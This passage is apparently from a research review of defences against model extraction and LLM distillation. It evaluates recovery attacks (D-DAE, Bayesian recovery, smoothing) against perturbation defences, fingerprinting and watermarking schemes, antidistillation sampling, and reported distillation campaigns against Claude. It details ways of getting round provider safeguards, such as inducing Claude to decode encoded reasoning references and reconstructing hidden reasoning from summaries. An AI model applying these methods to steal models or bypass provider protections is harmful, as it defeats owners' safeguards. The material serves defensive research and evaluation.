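The owner in this experiment had white-box access to the copy, although the paper elsewhere describes the method as working with black-box access. The owner computed *G* from the copy's real parameters and updated the target direction after every training step. A real owner has only a surrogate, and because this target direction singles out particular parameters, it is much less likely than the list of ones to carry over to a different network. The repeated updates are also unrealistic, because in an ordinary extraction attack the thief stores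 each answer once and reuses it for all 50 passes, so the owner can't adjust it as the copy changes.

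## Can an attacker undo the altered predictions?

A thief who knows how an owner alters posteriors can often estimate the originals and train on the estimates instead. In the most detailed test, such recovery attacks undid much or nearly all of MAD's protection. GRAD² alters posteriors in a similar way, but later tests of it compare only copies trained on the returned posteriors with copies trained on top labels, so they do not show how well it withstands recovery attacks.

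### Why an altered posterior gives away the original

A defence that keeps a model useful can change each posterior only within a limit, and MAD and GRAD² calculate the change by a fixed rule. An attacker can therefore use the returned posterior to narrow down what the original could have been.

In the four-class example of gradient redirection, the original posterior was 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the limit ε was 0.4, and the owner returned 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0. If the thief knows ε and how the owner ranked the classes, they can work out that class 3 gained 0.2 and that its original probability was therefore 0.2. The other three classes lost a total of 0.2, but the thief can't tell how much each one lost. If every division is equally likely, the thief's average guess adds a third of the 0.2 back to each of them, giving 0.667, 0.067, 0.2 and 0.067. This reduces the L1 distance to the true posterior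 from 0.4 to about 0.13.

MAD's alteration is easier to reverse. In the same example, MAD mixed the original prediction with one that put all the probability on class 3, and returned 0.525, 0.075, 0.4 and 0. Mixing shrinks the probabilities of all the other classes by the same fraction, so a thief who knows ε and the favoured class can work out that the second prediction made up 25% of the mix. Undoing the mixing gives exactly 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. GRAD² may resist recovery better because it sets some classes' probabilities to zero, which destroys information about them.

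A real thief doesn't know the ranking, which comes from the owner's private surrogate and changes with every image. But the GRAD² surrogate learns from the thief's own queries, and its target direction is a list of ones, so the thief could train a similar network to estimate the ranking. It is unclear how accurate that estimate would be.

### How thieves estimate the original

The crudest method is to keep only the top label, and it is the only one that Mazeika and colleagues compared with ordinary training. An attacker can also send several versions of each image, such as crops and mirror images, and average the predictions. If the defender's alterations differ between versions, they partly cancel out. This smoothing attack requires more queries, usually three times as many in published tests.

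D-DAE, an attack from 2023, trains a network to restore the original posteriors. Tang and colleagues implement it as follows:

1. The thief trains 20 small "shadow" models on some of the query pictures, using correct labels.
2. The thief applies the owner's defence to the shadow models' posteriors, which produces pairs of original and altered answers.
3. The thief trains a restoration network to turn the altered answers back into the originals.
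4. The thief runs the victim's answers through this network and trains the copy on the results.

The full attack also includes a detector that identifies the owner's defence. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) develops the same two steps further, with a detector designed to learn the differences between altered and unaltered answers. The improved attack raised the accuracy of copies by up to 82.42% against four defences and gave promising results on commercial services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Face++.

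Tang and colleagues add an attack based on Bayesian estimation. If the thief wants the smallest average squared error, the best guess is the average of all the originals that could have led to the returned answer, weighted by how likely each one is:

r\*(ŷ) = E[y | ŷ].

Here *y* is the original posterior and *ŷ* is the returned one. To approximate this average, the thief generates many possible posteriors, applies the defence to each, and stores each original and altered pair in a table. For every answer from the victim, the thief finds the entries with similar altered posteriors and averages their original posteriors.

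With 200 classes, there are too many possible posteriors to list, so Tang and colleagues sampled 20 around each of the victim's 50,000 true answers. They called this the partial Bayes attack. A real attacker would not have the true answers. Tang and colleagues reduced this advantage by spreading the samples widely and withholding which true answer belonged to which image, but the attack is probably still stronger than any a real attacker could run.

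### What recovery does to MAD

Tang and colleagues assume a thief who lacks the victim's training data but has pictures from a similar domain, knows the victim's architecture, and can reproduce the defence exactly. The thief can also send unlimited queries. In the experiments, the thief used 50,000 ordinary photographs and started the copy from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The owner could alter each posterior by an L1 distance of at most 1.0 and could not change the top label, so the victim's accuracy stayed the same.

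The table gives the accuracy of the copies. Caltech-256 contains photographs of 256 kinds of object.

| Defence and thief's method | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.32% |
| MAD, no recovery | 66.20% | 49.90% | 59.37% | 83.61% |
| MAD, top label only | 72.47% | 49.10% | 55.54% | 83.51% |
| MAD, smoothing | 68.36% | 48.84% | 60.81% | 84.07% |
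| MAD, D-DAE | 80.16% | 60.94% | 63.09% | 84.82% |
| MAD, D-DAE trained on the Bayes table | 81.62% | 69.16% | 64.22% | 86.84% |
| MAD, partial Bayes | 82.80% | 71.16% | 65.25% | 87.20% |

The partial Bayes attack made MAD almost ineffective on all four tasks. The ordinary D-DAE attack is more realistic because it did not use the victim's true answers. It recovered about a third of the accuracy that MAD had removed on CIFAR-10, half on CUB200 and five-sixths on Caltech-256.

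Recovery was less effective when the thief generated synthetic queries from a small set of pictures. On CUB200, the best copy made this way reached 11.48% against MAD, compared with 28.48% without a defence. Ordinary photographs produce much better copies, though, so few thieves would use synthetic queries.

Tang and colleagues cite GRAD² but did not test it. The original claim that GRAD² is robust is therefore supported only by the comparison with top labels, which does not test D-DAE or Bayesian recovery. The results for MAD give reason to doubt the claim, since MAD and GRAD² both calculate their alterations with a surrogate. Running D-DAE and Bayesian recovery on GRAD² would settle the question with fairly little effort.

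### ModelGuard

ModelGuard, Tang and colleagues' own defence, chooses altered posteriors that maximise the loss between the posteriors the thief recovers and the true ones. It keeps the limit on the L1 distance and never changes the top label. The owner doesn't know which recovery method the thief will use, so ModelGuard has two versions with different assumptions.

ModelGuard-W assumes that the thief trains on the answers as they arrive. For each query it minimises

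Σₖ ŷₖ log yₖ

within the limits. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so this moves probability to the classes that the victim considers least likely. Against a thief who does no recovery, it was the strongest defence on all four tasks and cut the accuracy of the CUB200 copy to 32.14%. The partial Bayes attack raised that to 67.69%.

ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible recovery and tries to make the returned answers carry as little information about the originals as it can. In technical terms, it minimises the mutual information between the two. Tang and colleagues prove that no recovery method can achieve an expected squared error below

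(NC / 2πe) exp(2h / NC),

where *N* is the number of queries, *C* the number of classes, and *h* the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the originals remain once the thief has seen the answers. For a single unknown probability, *NC* is 1. If the answer reveals only that this probability lies somewhere in a range 0.2 wide, with every value equally likely, *h* is log 0.2 and the minimum error is about 0.0023. Guessing the middle of the range gives 0.0033. The theorem limits how well a thief can restore the posteriors, but it doesn't say how accurate the resulting copy will be.

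ModelGuard-S keeps the thief uncertain by returning the same answer for many different posteriors. It keeps an ordered list of stored posteriors for each top label and returns the first one within distance ε of the true posterior. If none is close enough, it appends the true posterior to the list and returns it. Suppose the first entry for "cat" is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, and ε is 1.0. Images with true posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 both receive 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, so the thief cannot calculate from that answer which true posterior produced it.

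The first-match rule always gives a repeated query the same answer. Returning the nearest entry instead would distort the answers less, but it would leak information. As the list grew, an image sent twice could get two different answers, which would show that the image's posterior lay close to both. When Tang and colleagues tried the nearest-entry rule on Caltech-256, 2,335 of the 50,000 answers changed the second time. Averaging the two answers reduced the attacker's mean error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193.

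The next table shows the most accurate copy that any of the attacks produced against each defence.

| Defence | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | 82.81% | 71.35% | 65.44% | 86.58% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 82.78% | 71.61% | 65.59% | 87.13% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.83% | 67.69% | 62.54% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.17% | 55.56% | 59.74% | 85.36% |
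| Returning only the top label | 75.81% | 53.33% | 61.19% | 86.16% |

Tang and colleagues recommend ModelGuard-S as the strongest defence within the limits on distortion. On three of the tasks, however, it protects no better than returning only the label, despite its apparent lead. The best attack on the label-only service was smoothing, which restores some of the missing probabilities by averaging the labels for several crops of a picture. If two crops come back as "cat" and one as "dog", the thief records two-thirds cat and one-third dog. ModelGuard-S never changes the top label, so a thief can ignore its probabilities and use the same attack. The true figures for ModelGuard-S on those three tasks are therefore at least 75.81%, 61.19% and 86.16%.

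Excluding the two attacks that used the victim's true answers, averaged labels are the attacker's best option against both versions of ModelGuard on every task. ModelGuard-S is better seen as a way to give customers some probabilities at roughly the same risk as giving them none.

The altered probabilities remain fairly useful. A customer might use a low top probability to spot pictures unlike anything the model was trained on. This check had an AUC of at least 0.8 with a distance limit of 0.75, and in most cases it stayed above 0.7 up to a limit of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for labels alone. ModelGuard-S adds very little computing time, while ModelGuard-W slows the service down considerably.

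### Recovery can erase a planted mark

Some watermarks also work by altering the victim's answers, and recovery attacks can remove these watermarks before the copy learns them. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on several watermarked CUB200 models. The smoothing attack reduced DAWN's watermark success rate from 45.48% to 0.24% and MEA-Defender's from 69.40% to 4.00%.

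Their own method needs no retraining. For each query, it compares the victim's internal features with those for a set of marked images, and shifts the answer towards a chosen class when they are similar. It also switches some labels outright. On CUB200, the mark's lowest success rate was 25.60%, under the partial Bayes attack. The victim's accuracy was 80.13%, about two points below that of the other marked models.

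Xu and colleagues also gave an attacker matching pairs of clean and altered answers from a CIFAR-10 victim. The watermark's success rate then fell from 65.0% to 11.8%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 83.23% to 64.19%. Mazeika and colleagues propose using gradient redirection to plant a hidden watermark. This watermark also depends on altered posteriors, so an attacker who recovers the clean ones might remove it as well.

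### Later tests of GRAD²

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* retested GRAD² with the added victim error limited to one point and the L1 distance limited to 0.9. GRAD² raised the error of a CIFAR-100 copy from 56.89% to 60.77%, barely more than MAD's 60.27%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 18.03% to 21.56%, compared with 21.54% for MAD. The retest did not reproduce the clear lead over MAD that Mazeika and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

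That paper proposes a simple formula called Deception, which applies a version of Reverse Sigmoid only when the victim's top probability is above a threshold. Deception raised the error of the CIFAR-100 copy to 70.31%, and it took 0.11 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query, compared with 4.09 for GRAD² and 0.10 with no defence. On CUB200, GRAD² took 44 milliseconds. The researchers did not test Deception against recovery attacks. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the partial Bayes attack undid nearly all of Reverse Sigmoid's protection, so Deception could lose much of its advantage too.

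Two later papers compare GRAD² with defences that change the victim model itself. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds small classifiers at several depths of the victim network. Training encourages unfamiliar pictures to leave at an early classifier with an uninformative answer, while familiar ones go deeper. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the victim with three networks and averages their posteriors. The networks learn to imitate the victim while making a simulated copy fail.

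The attacker targeting the CUB200 model in the table queried it with 23,000 photographs from Caltech-256. The attacker targeting the CIFAR-10 model generated artificial queries, using different attacks for posteriors and for labels.

| Task and defence | Copy from posteriors | Copy from labels | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200, none | 55.49% | 31.29% | 81.18% |
| CUB200, MAD | 24.94% | 30.69% | 80.20% |
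| CUB200, GRAD² | 24.32% | 31.23% | 80.23% |
| CUB200, early exits | 15.32% | 16.01% | 80.13% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.36% | 84.67% | 94.91% |
| CIFAR-10, MAD | 78.06% | 84.06% | 94.58% |
| CIFAR-10, GRAD² | 79.33% | 84.28% | 94.65% |
| CIFAR-10, early exits | 53.91% | 76.51% | 94.34% |
| CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 95.46% |

Both papers give identical figures for GRAD² against thieves who use posteriors on CIFAR-10, so these count as one test. On both CUB200 and CIFAR-10, a thief facing GRAD² gets a better copy by training on labels instead of posteriors. On CUB200 that copy is still much worse than one made from an undefended service, but the owner could get the same protection by returning only labels. On CIFAR-10 almost no protection remains. If GRAD² returned any wrong labels, their effect was too small to notice.

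Early exits on CUB200 and MISLEADER on CIFAR-10 have the best results in the table. Early exits lowered accuracy for honest customers by about one point and roughly halved the average computation. MISLEADER slightly improved accuracy but runs three networks for every query. It is less clear how far either defence distorts the probabilities that customers see.

Both defences probably worked in large part because the thief's queries looked unlike the victim's training data. To worsen a copy trained on labels, an owner has to give the thief wrong labels while giving customers correct ones, which is much easier when the thief's pictures look different from the customers'. Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER to work without this difference. But against a thief whose pictures resemble the victim's training data, they report that it beats other defences by only a little more than 5% in many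 cases, and they leave thieves who adapt to the defence for future work.

### What correct labels give away

If an owner always returns the correct top label, a thief can still use those labels as training data, however much the probabilities change. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) shows that the probabilities may matter little. Its defence uses the same per-class values as gradient redirection, with a target direction that makes the surrogate agree less with the victim. It computes these values by comparing two slightly shifted versions of the surrogate, which takes two quick forward passes instead of double backpropagation. It then limits the change for each image so that the top label never changes.

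Copies trained on the altered posteriors were 17.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than copies trained on the unaltered ones. The alteration did not reduce the victim's accuracy. But the same copies were 17.1 and 29.7 points less accurate than copies trained on labels. An attacker who ignored the probabilities and trained on labels would therefore lose about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. In these tests, the attacker had images similar to the victim's training data. The CIFAR-10 victim also gave its top class a probability above 0.99999 for more than half of the images, so its posteriors contained little information beyond the label.

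A defender can respond by changing some labels, but this makes the victim much less accurate. When Ullah and Khojasteh removed the limit for each image, a moderate setting lowered the CIFAR-100 victim's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by only 5.9. The first labels to change were those the victim had predicted with low confidence. Each change could give a customer a wrong answer in place of a correct one, but it barely altered the posterior that the thief trained on.

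Random changes do no better. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a service that returns only labels and changes 10% of them at random, and the paper's own attack still outperformed the other attacks. If the service chooses at random each time, an attacker can send every query three times and take the majority label, which cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 3%. An owner can prevent this by always giving the same wrong label for the same image, but the attacker can then send slightly different crops of that image.

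### Spreading queries over many accounts

Some owners track how much each customer could have learned about the model, then add more noise, raise the price or refuse to answer. Tang and colleagues point out that this fails when an attacker sends a few queries from each of several accounts and pools the results. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign against its language model Claude, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, fewer than 700 per account on average. At that rate, the 50,000 queries in Tang and colleagues' experiments would require about 75 accounts.

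Pooling weakens GRAD², whose surrogate works best when it has trained on all of the thief's queries, but not defences that treat every answer alike, such as MAD. ModelGuard-S could also be vulnerable if each account has its own lists. The lists start empty, so the first query for each label always gets the true posterior, and a thief could keep opening accounts to collect unaltered answers. Using a single set of lists for all customers would prevent this, but Tang and colleagues do not specify which arrangement they intend.

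## Do the three ideas work for large language models?

All three ideas have counterparts for large language models, but so far none has stopped or exposed the kind of copying that AI companies complain about most, in which a rival trains a model on text generated by the victim model. The counterparts of SAC and MOVE are meant to detect models that contain the victim's parameters. Antidistillation sampling, the counterpart of gradient redirection, makes text less useful for training, but it also lowers the victim's accuracy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that copies can recover from it with further training.

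### What changes when the output is text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a posterior over a vocabulary of tens of thousands and draws one at random from it. The customer usually sees only the drawn tokens. In that case, the owner returns no posterior that could be altered, and can change only the probabilities used for each draw or the finished text.

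Training a copy on a language model's text resembles extraction from labels, with each token serving as a label. An answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 labels, each of which depends on the text before it. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes before its final answer, because the copy can learn the method from it as well as the result. Companies call this kind of copying distillation, although they also use the word for legitimately training a small model on the answers of their own large one.

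A copy rarely starts from random parameters. Many developers begin with a published model such as Llama or Qwen, so two products may derive from the same published model even though neither copied the other.

Rivals can also copy a model without imitating its answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes rivals who have a model grade answers and explain its criteria. Others use it to produce exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training reinforces the ones that score well. A grade or an exercise carries much less of the victim's behaviour than a full answer does, so there is little for fingerprinting to detect.

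### Who has accused whom

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks on their models. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave counts for three Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven. The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company.

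| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

Alibaba's total is about 820 times the number of queries in Mazeika and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Anthropic says that Alibaba added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company.

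Claude's interface returns an encoded reference to Claude's reasoning instead of the raw reasoning, which lets Claude pick up its reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into text.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about Chinese companies that copy American models. It names six companies, five from Anthropic's list plus StepFun, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The White House had made a broader accusation in April, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

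China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits alleging they trained on copyrighted work without permission.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic mentions mainly Claude Opus in its account of Moonshot's campaign. The agencies present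 no direct evidence that the Chinese government was involved, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and metadata that matched the public profiles of particular employees. These are the company's own records about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The records cover accounts, so they can show who collected the answers and sometimes how the collector processed them, but not how much of a released model's ability came from those answers. A reliable test of the suspect model would help to establish this.

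### Comparing models from the inside

REEF, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses reasoning similar to SAC's but compares language models' internal representations instead of their outputs. These representations are the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes while it processes a text.

The owner runs the same *m* texts through both models and takes each text's representation from a chosen layer. In the simplest version, the owner then multiplies each pair of representations number by number and adds up the products. This gives an *m* × *m* table for each model, *K* for the victim and *L* for the suspect. REEF compares the tables by a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

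CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)), with HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)².

The matrix *H* subtracts averages, so a constant shift in the representations doesn't affect the score, and tr sums the diagonal entries. The score ranges from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for patterns that differ only by rotation, scale or a constant shift.

Suppose the chosen layer has a single neuron, and its values in the victim for three texts are −1, 0 and 1. A suspect with the values −2, 0 and 2 scores 1, one with −1, 1 and 0 scores 0.25, and one with 1, −2 and 1 scores 0.

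As with SAC's matrix, reordering a layer's neurons has no effect, so a thief cannot hide a copy that way. The two layers being compared can also differ in size. In reported tests, REEF still recognised stolen models after fine-tuning, pruning, merging with other models and reordering.

The owner needs the suspect model's parameters to run the test. Xiong, Wu and colleagues argue in *iSeal* that this is impractical in a lawsuit, because a company could falsely accuse a rival just to get its model. The objection is weaker when the suspect model's parameters are already public. DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, for example, so any American company could have privately compared R1 with its own models.

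But REEF tests whether one model descends from another, and a model distilled from text does not descend from its teacher in this sense. In one experiment, Javaheri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The student started with Llama's parameters, and training on Claude's text only adjusted them. REEF would probably identify the student as a relative of Llama and find little connection with Claude. It would also find that two companies' fine-tuned versions of Llama resemble each other, even if neither company had stolen from the other.

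### Testing through the query interface

Most black-box tests for language models work more like IPGuard than like SAC. TRAP and ProFLingo, both from 2024, and RAP-SM, from 2025, search for a string of characters that, when the owner adds it to a prompt, makes the victim give a peculiar answer. With the right string, for example, a model asked for a random number always answers 314. If the same string makes the suspect give the same answer, the suspect probably has the victim's parameters or a fine-tuned version of them.

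Xiong and colleagues object that anyone can search for such strings, including someone who wants to claim another company's model. Distilled models pose a further difficulty because the string exploits the original model's particular parameters, which the student does not have. IPGuard's images had the same problem with classifiers and barely distinguished retrained copies from independent models.

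An owner could also adapt SAC directly by sending the same prompts to both models, converting each answer into a list of numbers with a separate embedding model, and comparing the two similarity matrices as before. Guan and colleagues tested SAC only on image models, and text brings new sources of error. A model's answers to the same prompt differ by chance, hidden instructions from the operator change a model's style, and competent models tend to agree about facts. The owner would need prompts on which independent models disagree, and many sampled answers to each prompt.

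Any black-box test also examines a service, which may not be answering with the company's own model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. If a test's queries had been among those relayed, the test would have found a perfect match with Claude, even if Kimi had learned nothing from Claude.

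### A planted mark that only a key can reveal

iSeal, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, plants a secret skill in the victim. They assume that the thief has stolen the model's parameters, runs the copy behind a query interface, and can both retrain it and edit its answers. A judge can only send prompts. The thief may also learn some of the test prompts during one lawsuit and pass them to another thief, who can train the mark away.

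1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set the parameters of a small network, the encoder. There are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible keys.
2. The encoder turns ordinary sentences, chosen by the authority, into scrambled strings.
3. The owner fine-tunes the language model to recover the sentences from the strings. The encoder stays fixed, and no part of it goes into the model.
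4. In a dispute, the judge scrambles a sentence, sends the string to the suspect and measures how much of the original wording comes back. Above a threshold, the judge treats the model as stolen.

The model learns to produce each sentence in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols so that the reader can repair a damaged message. The evidence therefore survives if the thief deletes or replaces some words. The judge picks a different sentence for the next dispute, so training the copy to forget the old one does not help the thief.

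Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate for iSeal on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Two older marks, which tie a secret prompt to a fixed answer, lost most of their effect within a few rounds of unlearning, while iSeal's mark survived. Scrambled strings made with a wrong key never triggered the mark, even when the key differed from the correct one in only one place.

Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, fell by one to three points for three of the four models in the paper's comparison, so its description of the performance loss as minimal is fair for those three. Mistral 7B's score, however, fell from 64% to 55%.

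The answer edits in the main comparison included deleting words, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing. A thief's service could instead refuse to answer the scrambled strings, which would give the judge nothing to compare. The strings would be easy to reject because, like MOVE's paintings, they look nothing like ordinary requests.

### Would a planted mark survive distillation?

iSeal's mark would be unlikely to pass to a model trained on the victim's text. The skill appears only when the victim receives a scrambled string, which a distiller has no reason to send. DeepTracer's explanation of why image watermarks disappear applies here too, since the mark is a separate task that the thief's queries never touch.

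A mark in the text itself has a better chance, because the student trains on it directly. An owner might favour certain words according to a secret rule and later check whether the suspect model favours them too. This is closer to MOVE, whose planted style also leaves answers correct. But Javaheri and colleagues note that text watermarks often break when someone rephrases the text, and distillers already do this. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days in which Zhipu fed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up. Any mark that survived this step would also have to survive the student's later training.

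### Choosing tokens that teach the wrong thing

The third idea, gradient redirection, carries over most directly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probability of each token so that a student learns badly from the resulting text. As in GRAD², the owner doesn't know the student, so they use a surrogate with parameters θ. The owner also picks a set of problems the student should fail at and measures the surrogate's loss ℓ on them.

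If the surrogate trained on a token *v*, its parameters would move in the direction ∇ log p(v). To a first approximation, its loss on the chosen problems would then change in proportion to

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log p(v | text so far; θ).

A positive value means that learning this token makes the surrogate worse at the problems. Gradient redirection calculates the same per-class values when its target direction is ∇ℓ and each token in the vocabulary is a class.

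Computing a separate gradient for each token would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues calculate *g* = ∇ℓ(θ) once, before the service starts, and store a second surrogate whose parameters are shifted slightly in that direction. Then

Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v | text so far; θ + εg) − log p(v | text so far; θ)] / ε,

with ε = 0.0001. One pass through each surrogate gives the values for the whole vocabulary. The victim then draws its next token with probabilities proportional to

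exp(log p_victim(v) / τ + λ Δ(v)),

where the temperature τ controls how random the draws are and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, τ is 1, and their values of λΔ are 0, 0.4 and 1. The new probabilities are about 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21. The least likely token, which harms the student most, now comes up about twice as often.

A language model's customer receives the sampled tokens, whereas a classifier's customer may need only the top label. If each token has a 1% chance of being harmful, a 500-token trace will contain at least one harmful token 99% of the time, and the model conditions every later token on it.

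The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and a victim with 7 billion parameters. The surrogate, from the Qwen family, and the student, from the Llama family, had about 3 billion each. Training on the victim's traces made the student worse than it had been before, while the victim kept 70% accuracy. Raising the temperature alone had this effect only after the victim's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The defence thus worked on a student from a different family than the surrogate, as GRAD² worked on a student with a different architecture. Running the surrogate twice for each token nearly doubles the computation, though the same surrogate would add proportionally little to that of a much larger victim.

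The stronger setting lowered the victim's accuracy by at least 12 points, to 70%, since a milder setting left it at 82%. The sample traces also show damage that accuracy does not measure. With accuracy at about 71%, the victim's trace for a question about a painter's sales included stray words such as "fiber" and a claim that its job was to provide a kind of web request. The victim then solved the problem again, clearly and correctly. A customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would find the trace useless, and a thief could discard it and train on the clean solution.

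### Later versions

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found the same problem in its own tests. Antidistillation sampling switched languages in the middle of English answers and produced meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was right. The paper's method, CALA, is meant to produce fluent traces that a student model learns little from.

Other successors leave the victim's sampling unchanged and alter the finished trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10% accuracy, close to random guessing. Rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy by as much as 34.7%, whereas antidistillation sampling and another defence, DOGe, lowered it. A gain that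 large suggests the rewriting step solves some of the problems itself, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to the defence.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also rewrites traces. It reports that this worked against students with up to 32 billion parameters, and that earlier methods had worked only against students below 4 billion.

A thief who notices the defence can discard the damaged traces or repair them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Nonsense like the painter's trace would fail these checks at once. To avoid detection, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) poisons only a few key steps of the reasoning, which it calls thought anchors. Student models trained on these traces did worse than those trained on unaltered ones.

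### When the copy keeps training

Up to September 2026, researchers had tested all of these defences by measuring the student as soon as it finished training on the traces. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a real rival would then train the student with reinforcement learning, as companies that build reasoning models usually do after distillation. They found that the combination beat either method alone in their experiments.

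Javaheri and colleagues trained a student with half a billion parameters on traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion, using three strengths of antidistillation sampling. These reduced the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%, so a teacher that scored 70% would fall to 63%, 49% or about 10%. The student did worse after distillation in each case. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and they did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and a company would struggle to sell a model that had lost 86% of its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much.

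A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs only occasional success. A student that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and training can then reinforce the successful answer. Damaged traces may lower the student's usual accuracy but still contain enough useful steps for it to learn to succeed occasionally.

The evidence is limited to experiments with small models and mathematics problems. The student in the main test of antidistillation sampling came from the Qwen family, and the paper warns that reinforcement learning on some Qwen models gives results that don't hold for other models. Nobody has published the same test for CALA or trace rewriting.

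Javaheri and colleagues also attacked a defence that companies do use. The interfaces for Claude, GPT and Gemini return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. The researchers gave each summary and final answer to a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and asked it to fill in the missing steps. They then trained a Llama student of the same size on the results.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, the researchers could compare the reconstructed traces with real ones, which they extracted by a method like the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek. After reinforcement learning, students trained on reconstructed traces performed about as well as those trained on real traces. In a version of the experiment with open models, the student trained on reconstructed traces had performed worse before reinforcement learning.

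Summaries and altered traces fail for a similar reason. If an answer explains a solution well enough for a customer, a thief can rebuild an approximate trace from it, and that trace doesn't have to match the original. The owner could leave steps out, but then a mathematician who asked for a proof would get an incomplete one.

### What companies use

No company appears to have announced that it uses gradient redirection or antidistillation sampling in a commercial service. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was still developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. By September the defences it listed were:

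- classifiers that look for extraction attempts and block them;
- bans on whole networks of linked accounts, where possible traced to one organisation;
- summaries of the model's reasoning;
- a restriction on editing the earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had used to make Claude reveal its reasoning;
- identity checks for suspicious accounts.

The US agencies recommend that companies go further and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. As SecureWorld describes the advice, a company might reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different correct derivation or vary the style, without telling the account holder. The agencies do not report that anyone has followed this advice.

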